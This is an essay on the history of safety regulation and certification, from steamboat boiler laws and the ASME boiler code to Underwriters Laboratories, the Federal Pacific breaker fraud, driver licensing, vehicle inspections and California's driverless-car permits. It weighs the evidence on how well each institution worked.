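New equipment is a more serious rival explanation. Around 1850 boats were adopting glass water gauges, stronger boiler ends and the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding the boilers while the boat was stopped. When the economists moved the law's start date in their model back to 1848 or 1850, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which counts against a change that began well before the act. The test doesn't rule out equipment that spread at about the same time as the act, and the law itself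 sped up the adoption of gauges.

The paper is a first draft with only eight years of data after the law. It also contains at least one slip, in a test of whether the whole relationship changed after 1852. The draft reports a statistic of 5.31, but the figures it prints give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold of 2.71. The 1852 law probably did reduce explosions, but the size of the reduction is hard to estimate. Because the law's parts took effect almost together, the data also can't separate the effects of the pressure test, the licensed engineers and the salaried inspectors. The economists attribute most of the reduction to the pressure test.

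They were disputing the account of the historian John G. Burke, whose 1966 article argued that an unregulated system failed and increasingly enlightened federal laws replaced it. The falling rate before 1852 is good evidence against the first half of that account, and the drop afterwards supports the second. People at the time could easily have missed the improvement, because they saw the number of disasters and not the risk per mile. A letter writer in Scientific American recalled that before the 1852 law disasters were "constantly on the increase".

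Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. They can't show this with their equation, which has no term for research, and the downward trend began before the Franklin Institute started its boiler tests. The most direct product of the Institute's research, the Evans safety guard, was also a disappointment. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) traces the history of this warning device, which was based on fusible alloy. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. It apparently worked badly, engineers called it a "humbug" that took away control of their own machinery, and it was out of use by the early 1860s.

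### Brockton

None of the steamboat laws applied to the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Just before 8 a.m. on 20 March 1905, one of its boilers exploded and brought down part of the building, where about 200 people were working. Fire trapped many of them in the wreckage. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), 58 people died and 117 others were injured.

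The owner had done what boiler insurers recommended. An inspector had examined the boiler in the maker's shop in 1891, when it passed a pressure test at 150 pounds, and it had been inspected and insured ever since. Hartford's inspector looked inside it on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it safe. It then stood idle until the day before the explosion. The engineer doesn't seem to have been at fault either. Massachusetts required a fusible plug that would melt if the water ran low, and searchers found this boiler's plug intact.

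The boiler had burst along a lap joint, where one curved plate overlaps the next and rivets hold the two together. A crack had apparently started on the inner face of the overlap, between the plates, and spread through the metal. The same kind of crack had killed Patrick Shields at Rochester in 1897. Such a crack would not show or leak until it broke through the plate or reached a rivet hole.

As at Rochester, Hartford had a strong interest in saying that nobody could have found the crack. But The Locomotive reported that two state inspectors at the inquest agreed with three insurance company inspectors that no known test would reveal it. The district attorney found no one criminally responsible, but said that the moral blame lay with the man who had devised this type of boiler.

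### From inspection to design

The overlap in a lap joint prevents the boiler shell from being perfectly round. Steam pressure pushes the shell towards a true circle, which bends the plates slightly at the seam. They bend again every time the boiler heats up and cools down, and a crack can eventually form. In a butt joint, the plates meet edge to edge, and the boilermaker rivets a strip of metal over the seam on each side. Pressure hardly bends these plates because they are in line, though a butt joint is no easier to inspect because the strips hide the seam.

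Engineers knew about butt joints long before Brockton, and some manufacturers wanted common rules. Hartford had supervised the construction of some boilers since 1879, according to *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Design World reports that ASME published a code for testing boilers in 1884, four years after its founding. In *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903), Colonel E. D. Meier reported that a boilermakers' committee on a uniform specification had met the federal steamboat inspectors that January. The manufacturers had a commercial motive, since a boiler built to one set of rules is easier to sell in many places.

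The engineers lacked the power to make anyone comply. Massachusetts supplied that power in 1907 by creating a Board of Boiler Rules, whose construction requirements had the force of law. Other states began to write their own rules, and makers might have to build the same boiler differently for each state. In 1911 Meier, by then president of ASME, set up a committee to write a single code. ASME published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition.

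The code turned the strength of a boiler into a calculation that a maker and an inspector could both check:

Maximum pressure = tensile strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency ÷ (radius × 5)

Joint efficiency is the strength of the seam as a share of the solid plate's, and the 5 is a safety factor. The Brockton boiler had plates three-eighths of an inch thick and a radius of 36 inches. If its steel could bear 55,000 pounds per square inch and its seam was 70 per cent as strong as the plate, the formula would allow about 80 pounds of pressure. But a hidden crack weakens the seam every year while the calculation still uses 70 per cent, so the safety factor protects the boiler only until the seam has lost that extra strength.

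Besides the formula, the code therefore required butt joints with strips on both sides for the lengthwise seams of any shell more than 36 inches across. The Brockton boiler was 72 inches across, so the new rules would have prohibited building it with a lap joint.

Some people doubt that the lap joint itself was to blame. In a 2010 railway preservation forum discussion of The Locomotive's article, Jim Templin argued that the real cause was the old practice of punching rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them so that it cracked. He pointed out that many lap-joint boilers ran safely for decades. The Locomotive had once blamed boilermakers who hammered the plate ends cold. A rule against lap joints may therefore have worked partly by ending old workshop practices along with the old design. On any of these accounts, the remedy was to change how makers built the boiler. More frequent inspection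 at Brockton would have found the crack only if it had already broken through.

ASME was a private society, and its code became binding only where a state or city adopted it. A boiler that one state's inspector had approved might need another inspection when it crossed a state line. In 1919 chief inspectors from several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to solve this problem. The board set a common examination for inspectors and kept a register of boilers built to the code, so that one state could accept a boiler inspected in another. Many of these inspectors worked for insurance companies, so Hartford's method continued under the code, which gave the insurer's inspector a legal standard to apply and let him check a boiler while it was still in the maker's shop.

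Boiler explosions became rare in the twentieth century, but the decline doesn't show how much effect the code had, because other things changed too. Steel improved, electric motors replaced steam engines in many mills, and welding eventually replaced riveted seams. The code also has no yearly rates like those that allow a test of the 1852 steamboat law. The argument for the code rests on mechanics instead, and it is strong in the case of the lap-joint crack.

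### The German inspection associations

German boiler owners found another way to combine private inspection with public law. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, local owners founded a society in 1866 to inspect and insure boilers. Owners elsewhere in Germany formed similar associations, which were private clubs like the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

German states, unlike Britain in 1870, required boiler inspection by law. Prussia and other states later excused members of recognised associations from the state's inspection, because the associations' engineers were already inspecting their boilers. Owners could then choose who inspected their boilers, but they still had to have them inspected. The German associations went on to inspect lifts, electrical equipment and cars, and grew into today's TÜV organisations (Technischer Überwachungsverein, or technical inspection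 association).

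## Electrical safety certification at Underwriters Laboratories

Hartford's inspectors could visit every boiler the company insured, but electrical goods were too cheap and numerous to inspect one by one. American fire insurers therefore backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested a few samples of a product and let the maker label the rest.

The insurers' interest grew out of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, where builders had run miles of new wiring close to flammable jute and plaster. They called in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. Merrill had already urged the Boston insurers to have electrical equipment tested before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. He checked the fair's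 wiring and exhibits, and the insurers agreed to cover the fair, at least partly because of his work.

The fair had no major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. But twelve firemen died in a non-electrical fire in the Cold Storage Building, most of them when a badly designed smokestack collapsed.

Two regional insurers' associations then gave Merrill the money to start the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us* names them as the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union. Merrill had two employees and $350 of equipment, and worked in a room above a fire patrol station.

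Merrill's first report, dated 24 March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. He found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and was no good as an electrical insulator. UL and other fire experts later helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools, but their fire tests did not assess what the fibres would do to people's lungs. A product can pass every test in a standard and still be dangerous in a way the standard doesn't cover.

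### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented insurance companies across the country, soon began helping to fund the laboratory. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. It became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901 and, according to *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), began offering its tests directly to manufacturers. A manufacturer paid one fee for the test and another for the labels if the product passed.

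By 1916 UL could support itself on these fees alone, according to *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014). The authorised history dates the financial split from the National Board to 1917. Both sides had reasons to want the split. The insurers worried about being drawn into lawsuits over UL's decisions, and Merrill didn't want outsiders to think that UL served the insurers.

Manufacturers owed the testing fee even if their product failed, as about half did. If UL had charged only for passes, honest testing would have cost it about half its testing income. The flat fee removed the most direct reason to be lenient, though UL still had to keep its customers. The insurers also kept some influence over UL. Councils of outside experts, many from insurance companies, had to approve its findings, and the National Board remained a major stockholder.

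UL became a non-profit corporation in 1936. The tax authorities disputed its exemption, and in 1943 a federal court sided with them, ruling that UL's work "may be good business, but it is not charity". Congress later restored the exemption.

### How a product earns the mark

Cheit traced UL 1482, the standard for woodstoves, in enough detail to follow a product through the whole process. Woodstoves mainly pose a fire hazard, although 26 of the standard's 61 pages concern optional electric blowers. UL certifies woodstoves much as it certifies lamps.

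Certification starts with a written standard. When a manufacturer submits a new type of product, UL's engineers draft the requirements themselves and refine them as they test more examples. They certified woodstoves against an unpublished standard for more than 25 years. In January 1978 UL sent the woodstove requirements to manufacturers and its council of fire experts for comment, and it published them the next year. The comments changed little that mattered to safety, and the main argument was over the warning label.

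Next, the engineers test samples. They swing a 20-pound sandbag against the chimney connector and drop the stove ten times from one inch. They also light fires in it, including a flash fire meant to imitate burning a Christmas tree or a cardboard box. The manufacturer chooses how far the stove stands from the wall. During the tests, exposed parts of the wall may get no more than 117°F hotter than the room. If the stove passes at 36 inches, the label gives 36 inches as the safe distance.

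The figures are less scientific than they look. To test a glass door, the engineers swing a two-inch steel ball into it from a height of 16.25 inches. One of them told Cheit that this imitated an accidental jab with a poker, and that the swing "seemed about right". UL's standard for portable video recorders includes a similar test.

When a stove passes, UL lists it, and the manufacturer may put the UL mark on every unit of the same design. To check that later units match the sample, UL's inspectors visit the factory unannounced, about four times a year, according to Cheit. In 1984 manufacturers used more than 2.5 billion labels at 35,381 sites. If each site had four visits, that was one visit for roughly every 18,000 labels. Between visits, the buyer depends on the manufacturer's own quality control.

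UL also assumes that most customers follow instructions. If the manual forbids putting a grate in the stove, the engineers test it without one, although many people use grates and the fire burns hotter when they do. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, marked down a UL-approved stove because sparks could escape through its air inlets. UL did not count this as a defect because the installation rules required a floor protector.

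The largest gap in the standard concerned creosote, a tarry substance that builds up in chimneys and can catch fire. Creosote accounted for about 60 per cent of woodstove-related fires, but UL had no test for it. UL told critics that research under way might eventually lead to one, but a UL engineer told Cheit that there were no plans to develop a test unless the industry asked for it and helped to pay. A test would have been technically difficult to develop because the amount of creosote depends on the wood and on how people burn it. Still, it is a little worrying that UL was waiting for its customers to request a test for the leading cause of woodstove fires.

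### Why the mark is hard to avoid

UL is a private body and can't forbid anyone to sell an untested lamp. It relies on others to require its mark. Fire insurers did this first by making coverage conditional on UL-approved building materials.

The National Electrical Code made the mark harder to avoid. This set of rules for wiring buildings first appeared in 1897 and is now published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body. States and cities have adopted the Code as law across most of the United States, and local inspectors enforce it. Inspectors can see whether a wire is thick enough, but they can't take a circuit breaker away to test it, so they look for the mark of a recognised laboratory.

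UL's standards and the Code cover different things. A ground-fault circuit interrupter, for example, cuts off the power when current leaks from a circuit, perhaps through someone's body. UL's standard covers how the device must perform, while the Code requires such protection in bathrooms, along kitchen worktops and outdoors. The device protects people only if it is installed and trips when it should.

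Large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also requires approval by a recognised laboratory for many kinds of equipment. By the time Cheit was writing, people in the business commonly said that no one could sell an electric appliance in the country without a UL listing.

Some laws now refer to UL's standards by name. In 2023 New York City required electric bikes and scooters sold or rented there to be certified to them. That year the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, made UL's standard for products with button batteries compulsory, to stop children from swallowing the batteries. Much of the demand for UL's mark comes from the law. Mises Daily's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996) praised UL as an "unsung hero of the market economy", which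 describes its origins better than its present position.

### Rival laboratories and the 2024 share sale

These rules also protected UL from competition. The National Bureau of Standards estimated around 1980 that at least 100 American organisations were certifying products. But building codes usually called for approval by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory such as Underwriters Labs", and a lesser-known laboratory might not qualify. Some insurers charged manufacturers more for liability cover if they used one of UL's rivals. Officials at UL admitted privately that it had a monopoly in many product areas.

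In 1988 OSHA set up a formal programme to recognise testing laboratories. UL's rivals could then give the approvals that workplace rules required, if they met OSHA's criteria. These rivals often test against UL's standards, and some charge less than UL, partly because they don't have to pay to write standards. Buyers of certified products therefore often rely on UL's judgement about what to test, even when another laboratory does the testing.

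UL kept growing, and IAEI Magazine's *A Century of Safety Standards* (2003) reported that more than 17 billion UL marks appeared on products each year. But its rivals, many of them for-profit, were taking a larger share of the market for fire safety certification. Lytton reports that UL restructured in 2012 to compete with them. A non-profit parent kept the standards and public education, while for-profit businesses took over testing and certification.

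The organisation split again in 2022. UL Research Institutes does research and UL Standards & Engagement writes the standards, both as non-profits. UL Solutions does the testing for profit and now also offers a certificate for AI products. In April 2024 investors bought about $950 million of its shares, valuing the company at about $7 billion.

Brady (2023) wrote in *129 Years* that the three bodies work independently toward a common mission. The separation wasn't complete, because Brady was then president of one non-profit and chair of the other's board. The non-profit side also has a financial interest in the sale of tests, because UL Solutions still has a non-profit parent.

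### Marks obtained by fraud

Some sellers forge the UL mark instead of having their products tested. A UL programme with US customs led to the seizure of about 1.8 million products with counterfeit marks, including extension cords and electric fans. Federal Pacific Electric's case is more troubling because its circuit breakers carried genuine UL labels.

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit carries too much for its wires. UL's calibration tests check that the breaker carries its rated current without tripping and trips within a set time when the current is higher. A bad breaker can go unnoticed for decades, until an overload occurs.

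Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought Federal Pacific in 1979. Reliance's engineers tested Federal Pacific's Stab-Lok breakers and found signs of a defect, and in June 1980 Reliance told the CPSC that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. In the announcement, reproduced by the home inspection website InspectApedia as *FPE Fraud Reliance Press Release*, a Reliance spokesperson said that the UL labels on most of Federal Pacific's breakers appeared to have been "obtained through improper practices". Reliance added that the breakers it was then making did pass.

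Reliance went further in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission for March 1982, alleging that Federal Pacific had used "improper and deceptive practices" for many years to secure its listings (InspectApedia, *FPE Fraud SEC Report*). Reliance was in litigation with the successor to the firm that had sold it Federal Pacific, so it had a reason to blame the previous management. But government tests supported the main point. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983) confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests.

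The agency did not decide whether this made the breakers dangerous. Reliance argued that they would trip reliably at most overloads, and that at the few levels where they might not, the current was too low to overheat household wiring. Agency staff had too little data to accept or refute this argument, and the agency closed the case in March 1983. Readers could easily take its announcement to mean that the breakers were safe, and in 2011 the agency added a note advising electricians and home inspectors to read it carefully.

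The engineer Aronstein (2007) was much blunter in *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels*, writing that Federal Pacific had "cheated on its testing" and that this was why millions of homes had defective breakers. A later edition, *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024), notes that a New Jersey court found the company had committed fraud in both testing and labelling.

Both of UL's checks, the sample tests and the factory visits, missed the deception. A new owner exposed it by running its own tests and reporting the results. We can't infer from one case how often this happens among thousands of product types. But ten years after Reliance went to the government, Cheit could still describe UL as "remarkably free of scandals or horror stories", so a good reputation is weak evidence that such frauds are rare.

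### Private standards compared with public ones

The National Commission on Product Safety, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed in 1968, pointed to the certifiers' dependence on manufacturers a decade before the Federal Pacific disclosure. Its summary findings appear in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970). The commission estimated that accidents involving household products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000. These figures include accidents with products that no laboratory had tested, so they don't show how certified goods performed.

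The commission described the protection from independent laboratories as "substantial", but "theoretically flawed by the laboratory's economic dependence on the goodwill of the manufacturer". This was an argument about incentives, and the summary doesn't count any tests that went wrong because of them. The commission rejected government testing of every product before sale as far too expensive. It wanted a new federal agency that could set compulsory standards and, where necessary, require tests by government-accredited laboratories. When the committee's chairman asked who would pay for the tests, the commission's chairman, Arnold Elkind, said the manufacturer would. The commission therefore kept the payment arrangement it had criticised and looked to government accreditation to keep the laboratories honest.

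It was harsher about voluntary standards, which it said let the least responsible firms in an industry hold back the others. The creation of the CPSC by Congress in 1972 gave Cheit a good opportunity to test this view. He chose four subjects on which a private body and a federal agency had both written a safety standard. He counted a standard as reasonable if credible evidence showed more than trivial benefits and the costs were not clearly excessive.

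| Subject | Private standard | Public standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | CPSC: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | American Gas Association: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |
| Grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
| Aircraft fires | NFPA: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict |

Two of the four private standards were reasonable, one was too strict and one was too lax. Of the four public standards, two were too strict and none was too lax. Lytton's summary of these results is too generous to the private bodies, because he describes their standards as mostly reasonable and otherwise more often too strict than too lax. Four pairs are too few to rank the two sectors, and Cheit's test was deliberately easy to pass. UL's woodstove standard passed even though it did not address creosote.

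The comparison is still good evidence that private standards don't always sink to the level of the least responsible firm. UL faces less of this risk than a trade association, because its own engineers write the standards and can use them without every manufacturer's agreement. Insurers, firefighters and companies that stand to profit from selling safety equipment also often press private committees for stricter rules.

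Cheit also found that the private standard came first in all four cases and that private bodies tended to keep revising their standards. Agencies often acted after a disaster, wrote one rule and did not revise it. For example, under pressure from Congress after a fire on an Air Canada flight, the FAA's staff required household smoke detectors in aircraft lavatories, although UL had written to explain why they were unsuitable.

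UL's woodstove standard had much better compliance than the CPSC's federal labelling rule, even though only the CPSC's rule was compulsory. But the share of stoves that were certified rose sharply after the CPSC proposed its rule, so some of UL's success came from the threat of regulation.

### Evidence on fires and shocks

There seems to be no published estimate of how many fires or electric shocks UL has prevented. Lytton relies on the historian Scott Gabriel Knowles, who credits UL with leading a new profession that reduced fire risk, but Lytton offers no figures and says the data on fire standards are incomplete. Any estimate would need to separate the effect of UL's tests from those of the National Electrical Code, which dates from the same decade, and of general improvements in wiring and appliances. Comparing cities wouldn't easily separate the effects of UL's tests and the Code, because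 a city that enforces the Code usually requires listed equipment too.

Woodstoves show how hard the figures are to interpret. Government studies found that owners caused almost all woodstove fires, mostly through poor installation or maintenance. A UL spokesman took this as evidence that the standard worked. But the same pattern would appear if the standard covered hazards that rarely caused fires in the first place. An engineer at the National Bureau of Standards told Cheit that the standard could be much tighter, but that this probably wouldn't improve safety much.

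In 1991 UL began requiring automatic garage door openers to have two forms of protection against trapping people. UL Standards & Engagement found in a 2023 analysis that the danger fell significantly afterwards. The finding is plausible, but the organisation that produced it also writes the standard. Congress had already made such protection compulsory in 1990, so some of the reduction is due to the law.

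The Federal Pacific breakers could have provided a better test. Many homes had breakers that carried the mark without meeting the standard, while similar homes had breakers that had honestly passed. Comparing fires in the two groups, adjusted for the age of the wiring, would give some idea of what the calibration tests are worth. The 2024 edition of Aronstein's report estimates yearly deaths and losses from the defects, but it also urges owners to replace the breakers, so its estimate needs an independent check. The CPSC could have investigated in 1983, but it estimated that gathering the data would cost several million dollars of its $34 million yearly budget, and it decided to spend the money on hazards it already knew about.

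## Driver licensing and vehicle registration

American states check drivers as well as cars, because a car's safety depends heavily on its driver, who may be drunk, asleep or inexperienced. Most states give this work to a department of motor vehicles (DMV). A lamp, by contrast, works much the same whoever switches it on, so testing the lamp covers most of what can go wrong.

The department registers cars, licenses drivers and usually checks that owners have insurance. Some states also require periodic car inspections. People often deal with all of this at the same counter, but the jobs began at different times, and a state can do one without the others. Missouri, for example, licensed drivers for 49 years before it began examining them.

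### Britain's Red Flag laws

Britain regulated self-propelled road vehicles before petrol cars existed. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. The speed limit was four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns, and offenders faced fines of up to £10.

Parliament had some reason to worry about the vehicles it was regulating, steam traction engines that weighed as much as 14 tons. Members described fatal accidents and nine-foot-wide machines on twelve-foot roads. But according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, railways and horse-carriage operators also lobbied for the limits because they feared competition. One member, Ayrton, objected that slow engines would obstruct other traffic more, and thought that in London ten miles per hour might be better than two.

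The act covered every road vehicle not powered by animals, so it applied to the one-ton petrol cars that German engineers developed in the 1880s as well as to 14-ton engines. An 1878 amendment dropped the flag requirement and cut the distance to 20 yards, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. In 1896, Parliament exempted light cars from this rule and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour.

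People have long argued that these laws deprived Britain of an early lead in making cars. The law review note repeats the argument but says that proving it is beyond its scope. The laws probably did slow the British industry, because for about ten years a new car was nearly useless on a British road, while French and German firms could sell theirs at home. The laws can't have held petrol cars back for three decades, since the first petrol cars appeared only around 1885. They may also have discouraged lighter steam carriages before then, but that is harder to judge. The drafters could have avoided much of the damage by basing the rules on a vehicle's weight or brakes instead of its source of power.

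### From number plates to driving tests

Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 required owners to register their cars and display a registration number. Drivers needed a licence but did not have to pass a test. The Act also raised the speed limit to 20 miles per hour. New York State had begun registering cars in 1901. *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?* (Nix, 2016) reports that Massachusetts and Missouri were the first states to require a driver's licence, in 1903, also without a test.

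Licensing and registration together make drivers traceable, even when the licence requires no test. A motorist who knocks someone down can be a mile away in two minutes, and is usually a stranger to the victim. If a witness remembers the number plate, the police can find the owner, a court can impose a fine, and the injured person knows whom to sue. The state can also punish repeated bad driving by taking away the licence, even if the driver never took a test.

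A license plate identifies a car's owner, who may not have been driving, and a driver whose license is suspended can still drive. There also doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how many crashes registration prevents. Most places introduced it while cars were still rare, so researchers have little to compare it with.

Tests for all drivers came later. Chicago had an 18-question exam in 1899, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Driver's License Used to Say Who Can Drive*, and in 1908 Rhode Island became the first state to examine drivers in general. Some states started with chauffeurs, who drove for a living. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 and other drivers from 1920. A count from the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) shows that 23 of today's 50 states licensed drivers at the end of 1930, but only 14 examined them.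 South Dakota was the last state to do either, introducing licences in 1954 and an examination in 1959. New drivers in every state now take tests of vision, knowledge and driving ability, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Licensing*.

Britain made its driving test compulsory in June 1935 for people who had started driving since April 1934. Road deaths fell from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935. A 30-mile-per-hour speed limit in built-up areas, which also took effect in 1935, is a more likely cause of such a quick fall, because most drivers had never taken the test.

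The licence also became a convenient proof of identity as states added a photograph, height and eye colour, though its inventors had not planned this use. California put the photograph on the front in 1958. Bartenders and bank clerks now rely on the card to identify customers. DMVs therefore have to establish who people are as well as whether they can drive, and licences now carry holograms and microprinting to deter forgers. Someone whose licence is suspended can lose a convenient identity card as well as the right to drive, although states also issue identity cards to people who don't drive.

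### Compulsory insurance and crash tests

A victim who traces a careless driver may still get nothing if the driver has no money. In 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to require every car owner to have liability insurance. The state enforced the rule by refusing to register a car or issue a number plate until the owner proved they were covered. The insurance paid for injuries to other people, up to the limits of the policy, whereas Hartford's early boiler policies had covered only property.

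Other states were slow to follow, and insurers opposed such laws for decades because they feared that states would make them cover bad drivers and then control their prices. Hartford sent an inspector to each customer, but car insurers set premiums largely by the driver's age, claims and traffic offences, and get the record of offences from the DMV.

Compulsory insurance may have made driving somewhat more dangerous. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them adopted such laws, and reported in 2004 that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. They attributed this to moral hazard. They used statistical methods to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states, so their result is less certain than one from a trial would be. Even if it is right, the laws may be worthwhile, because their main purpose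 was to compensate victims.

American insurers also fund research to reduce their losses. They founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and since 1995 it has published ratings from its own crash tests. In the original test, 40 per cent of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The institute generally buys the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't send specially prepared samples. The insurers who fund it save money when cars protect people better, whereas UL depends on fees from the companies whose products it tests.

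IIHS reports that drivers of cars rated good in this test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. People who choose safer cars may also drive more carefully, but that matters less when comparing only people who have already crashed. IIHS was evaluating its own test, so an independent check would be useful, although a difference this large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

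### Do lessons and licences make drivers safer?

The best-known experiment on driver education took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s. Researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to an intensive course, a short course or no course at school. Students who took the intensive course and got a licence seemed to have slightly fewer crashes at first. But in 1986 Adrian Lund and colleagues at IIHS compared everyone in the original groups, licensed or not, and found that the intensive course led students to get licences sooner and that the students assigned to it had more crashes overall.

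The IIHS comparison is better for deciding whether to offer the course, because a course that makes each driver a little safer can still increase crashes if it puts more 16-year-olds on the road. *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* describes a review of nine studies that found no convincing evidence that high-school courses reduced teenage crashes, along with evidence that they did harm by leading to earlier licences.

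The courses in those studies may have been poor, so better ones could still work. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a trial in Pennsylvania that will randomly assign 999 learners to professional lessons in a car, online hazard training or an unrelated online course. The researchers will follow them for six months after they get a licence. They note that states with mandatory training have lower crash rates among new drivers, but that nobody has established this effect in rigorous controlled studies.

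Passing the examination is not good evidence either. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people in a place where only applicants under 18 had to take driver education. The younger applicants did better on the examination than those aged 18 to 24. The lessons may have helped, but families who can pay for lessons at 16 probably differ in other ways from families whose children wait.

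Graduated licensing has better results. Beginners first drive with a supervising adult, then alone but with limits on risky driving, such as late at night or with several young passengers. Queensland, for example, began requiring 100 supervised hours in 2007 (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies and found 19 per cent fewer crashes under graduated licensing (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 25 per cent), but rated the quality of this evidence as low.

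Most of the research is observational, because legislatures don't usually assign laws at random. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* lists a 1999 review of seven studies that found no reduction in crashes and a 2011 review of 34 studies that found a reduction. Comparing young drivers with older ones helps separate a law's effect from other changes over time. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that after one graduated licensing law in 2007, crashes fell by 37 per cent among drivers aged 16 and 17 and by 15 per cent among those aged 25 to 29, whom the law did not target. If the younger drivers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the older ones, the law reduced their crashes by about 26 per cent.

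Graduated licensing may not have made teenagers better drivers. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* says that it works mainly by delaying licences and limiting the opportunities to crash. This still prevents injuries, but teenagers lose some freedom and their parents have to drive them around a good deal.

### Vehicle inspections

The strongest study in this field tested car inspections in Norway. Researchers randomly assigned about 204,000 cars to three groups: 46,000 received an inspection every year for three years, 46,000 received one inspection, and 112,000 received no inspection. Stein Fosser reported in 1992 that the inspected cars were in better mechanical condition afterwards but had accidents just as often.

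Hartford never published a comparison like this for boilers. Finding and repairing defects made no detectable difference to accidents, which is a reason not to judge inspectors by how many defects they find. The repairs most likely had little effect because worn parts cause few crashes compared with drivers' mistakes, whereas a hidden crack can destroy a boiler even when the operator does everything correctly. The trial could have missed a reduction of a few per cent, and the result might have been different in a country where cars were in much worse condition.

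American states provide weaker evidence of the same kind. New Jersey stopped inspecting the mechanical condition of ordinary passenger cars in 2010. Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley compared the state with a weighted combination of other states chosen to match its earlier record, and reported in 2018 that ending the inspections had not led to more accidents from car failure. Texas ended safety inspections for most private vehicles in January 2025.

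### The long fall in deaths per mile

American roads became much safer while states were introducing driving tests. The death rates below are National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reprint for comparison with steamboats. The last column shows how many of today's 50 states examined drivers by the end of each period, according to the federal table.

| Years | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | States with a driver examination |
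| --- | --- | --- |
| 1923–27 | 18.2 | 13 |
| 1928–32 | 15.6 | 18 |
| 1933–37 | 15.6 | 29 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 | 41 |
| 1957 | 6.0 | 49 |
| 1967 | 5.5 | 50 |
| 1977 | 3.4 | 50 |
| 1987 | 2.6 | 50 |

The spread of driver examinations doesn't match changes in the death rate very well. Eleven states began examining drivers between 1933 and 1937, but the death rate hardly changed. A test applies mostly to new drivers, so its effect might take years to appear, and the rate did fall by a third over the next decade. But wartime speed limits and petrol rationing also affected the rate in that period. Every state had an examination by 1967, and the death rate still halved over the next twenty years.

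Vehicle design better explains much of the later fall. After Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, the federal government began requiring features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets these standards, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts. The total includes lives saved by features that manufacturers introduced before the government required them, so it overstates what the standards achieved.

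The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Some drivers may have done so, but a complete cancellation is hard to reconcile with the continued fall in deaths. Better roads, faster medical care, seat belt laws and action against drunk driving also contributed to that fall. The death rate had already dropped by two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, before the federal standards, so no single institution was responsible for the whole improvement.

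### Permits for driverless cars

A driverless car has no driver for the state to test or whose licence it can suspend. California instead requires the manufacturer to apply for a permit. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) bar anyone from operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as state law and the DMV's rules allow.

In California, a manufacturer of autonomous vehicles must first test them with a human driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary. It can then apply to test without a driver, and finally to deploy the vehicles commercially. The DMV's current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).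 Manufacturers must also show that they can pay damages, and robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

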